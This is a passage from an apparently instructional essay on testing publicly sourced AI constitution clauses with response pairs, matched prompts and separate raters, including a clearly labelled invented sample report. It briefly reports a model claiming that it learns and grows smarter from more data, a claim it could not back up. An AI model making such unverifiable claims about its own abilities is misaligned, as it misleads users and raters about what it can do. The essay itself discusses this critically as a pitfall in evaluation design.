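2. **Can a written response carry out the behavior, rather than only promise it?** If not, record what the system does, or ask people to choose between described policies.
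3. **Can one response to one prompt follow or break the clause?** If the clause concerns equal treatment, use matched prompts. If it has a condition, use prompts on both sides. If it is about lasting effects, run a trial over several weeks.
4. **Can raters tell which response follows it, given a few sentences of background?** If not, have outside checkers measure it.
5. **Could a response follow it and still serve the user badly?** If not, the clause is another name for quality, and the designer should collect specific criteria for each prompt.

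An ordinary response pair can test a clause if the answer to every question is yes.

A single pair of responses can test the principle **"Most friendly."** It prescribes one behavior, which raters can recognize in a single response. A friendly response can also be wrong or useless. The designer can give the same advice in both responses and add a few warm words, but no flattery, to one of them.

**"Most indicates learning from mistakes and improvement."** This statement fails the second question if the voters meant that the system should get better over time. A response can only claim that it does. When Huang and colleagues asked whether their two models could learn new things, the one trained on the public constitution replied "Absolutely!" and claimed to become smarter with more data. The other said it couldn't learn from experience. If raters preferred the first reply, they would be rewarding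 a claim they couldn't check. Researchers could instead give successive versions of the system the same questions and count the mistakes that disappear.

A narrower reading passes all five questions. After a user points out an error, one response corrects it silently and the other first acknowledges what the assistant got wrong. The correction is the same in both, so raters' choices would show whether they want the acknowledgment.

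**"Most understanding of, adaptable, accessible, and flexible to people with disabilities"** fails the first question because it contains at least four behaviors, which Huang and colleagues combined from three statements. Once separated, these behaviors need different treatment.

- *Accessible* is partly about the product. A response can't show whether the app's buttons work with a screen reader, the software that reads a screen aloud to blind users, so testers have to try the app. The text itself can be more or less accessible, however. Suppose a user who mentions using a screen reader asks for directions to a station. One response draws a map with keyboard characters, which the software would read out as a string of symbols, and the other gives the same route in sentences.
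- *Adaptable* and *flexible* fail the third question, since they describe how responses change from one user to another. The designer can send the same request with and without the mention of a screen reader and check whether the format changes. Equal treatment would be the wrong standard here, because treating the two users equally well may require different answers.
- *Understanding* can go into an ordinary pair if the designer chooses a specific behavior, such as answering a wheelchair user's question about hiking trails without expressing pity.

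The fourth question matters most for this principle. A sighted rater may think the keyboard map looks clever, and someone who has never used a wheelchair may not notice a condescending phrase. The people the principle is meant to serve can tell the difference. A representative sample of 1,000 adults will contain few screen-reader users, so the designer has to recruit them separately and report their ratings separately.

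### Reporting the clauses without a test

A consultation that tests its statements should publish a result for every clause, including those it couldn't test. Otherwise readers may assume that the missing clauses passed or that the public rejected them. Each entry needs the original wording, the votes in each opinion group, the reason why a response pair wouldn't work, any substitute test with its results, and who did the rating or checking. An entry with invented figures might read:

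Both opinion groups endorsed the statement "Everyone should be treated equally well." We did not test it with response pairs because one response cannot show equal treatment. Instead, we sent each of 200 requests under two different names. Judges found the two answers equally detailed in 184 cases, and in the other 16, neither name had a clear advantage. We have not asked whether people would accept shorter answers for everyone to keep treatment equal.

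The matched prompts measured the assistant's behavior, but the public's preference is still unknown. An organization shouldn't describe a clause as "tested" when only one of the two has been measured.

The report should also list the statements that moderators removed and the moderators' reasons, as Huang and colleagues did for a few examples. Some of those reasons depend on what the system could do at the time, so the organizers should review the list whenever the system gains an ability such as searching the web or sending messages.

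If a statement is too vague to test, the organizers can ask the participants for more detail. Huang and colleagues suggest that templates or specific questions could produce more precise principles in future consultations. For example, the organizers could ask people who voted for "as helpful as possible" to describe an occasion when an assistant let them down.

Developers shouldn't label training pairs using a clause that failed the five questions. As with the two refusals to help with a burglary, the feedback model would still return probabilities, and the label would look the same as one based on a visible difference. Developers should therefore report which clauses they left out of this step and how else, if at all, they tried to make the assistant follow them.
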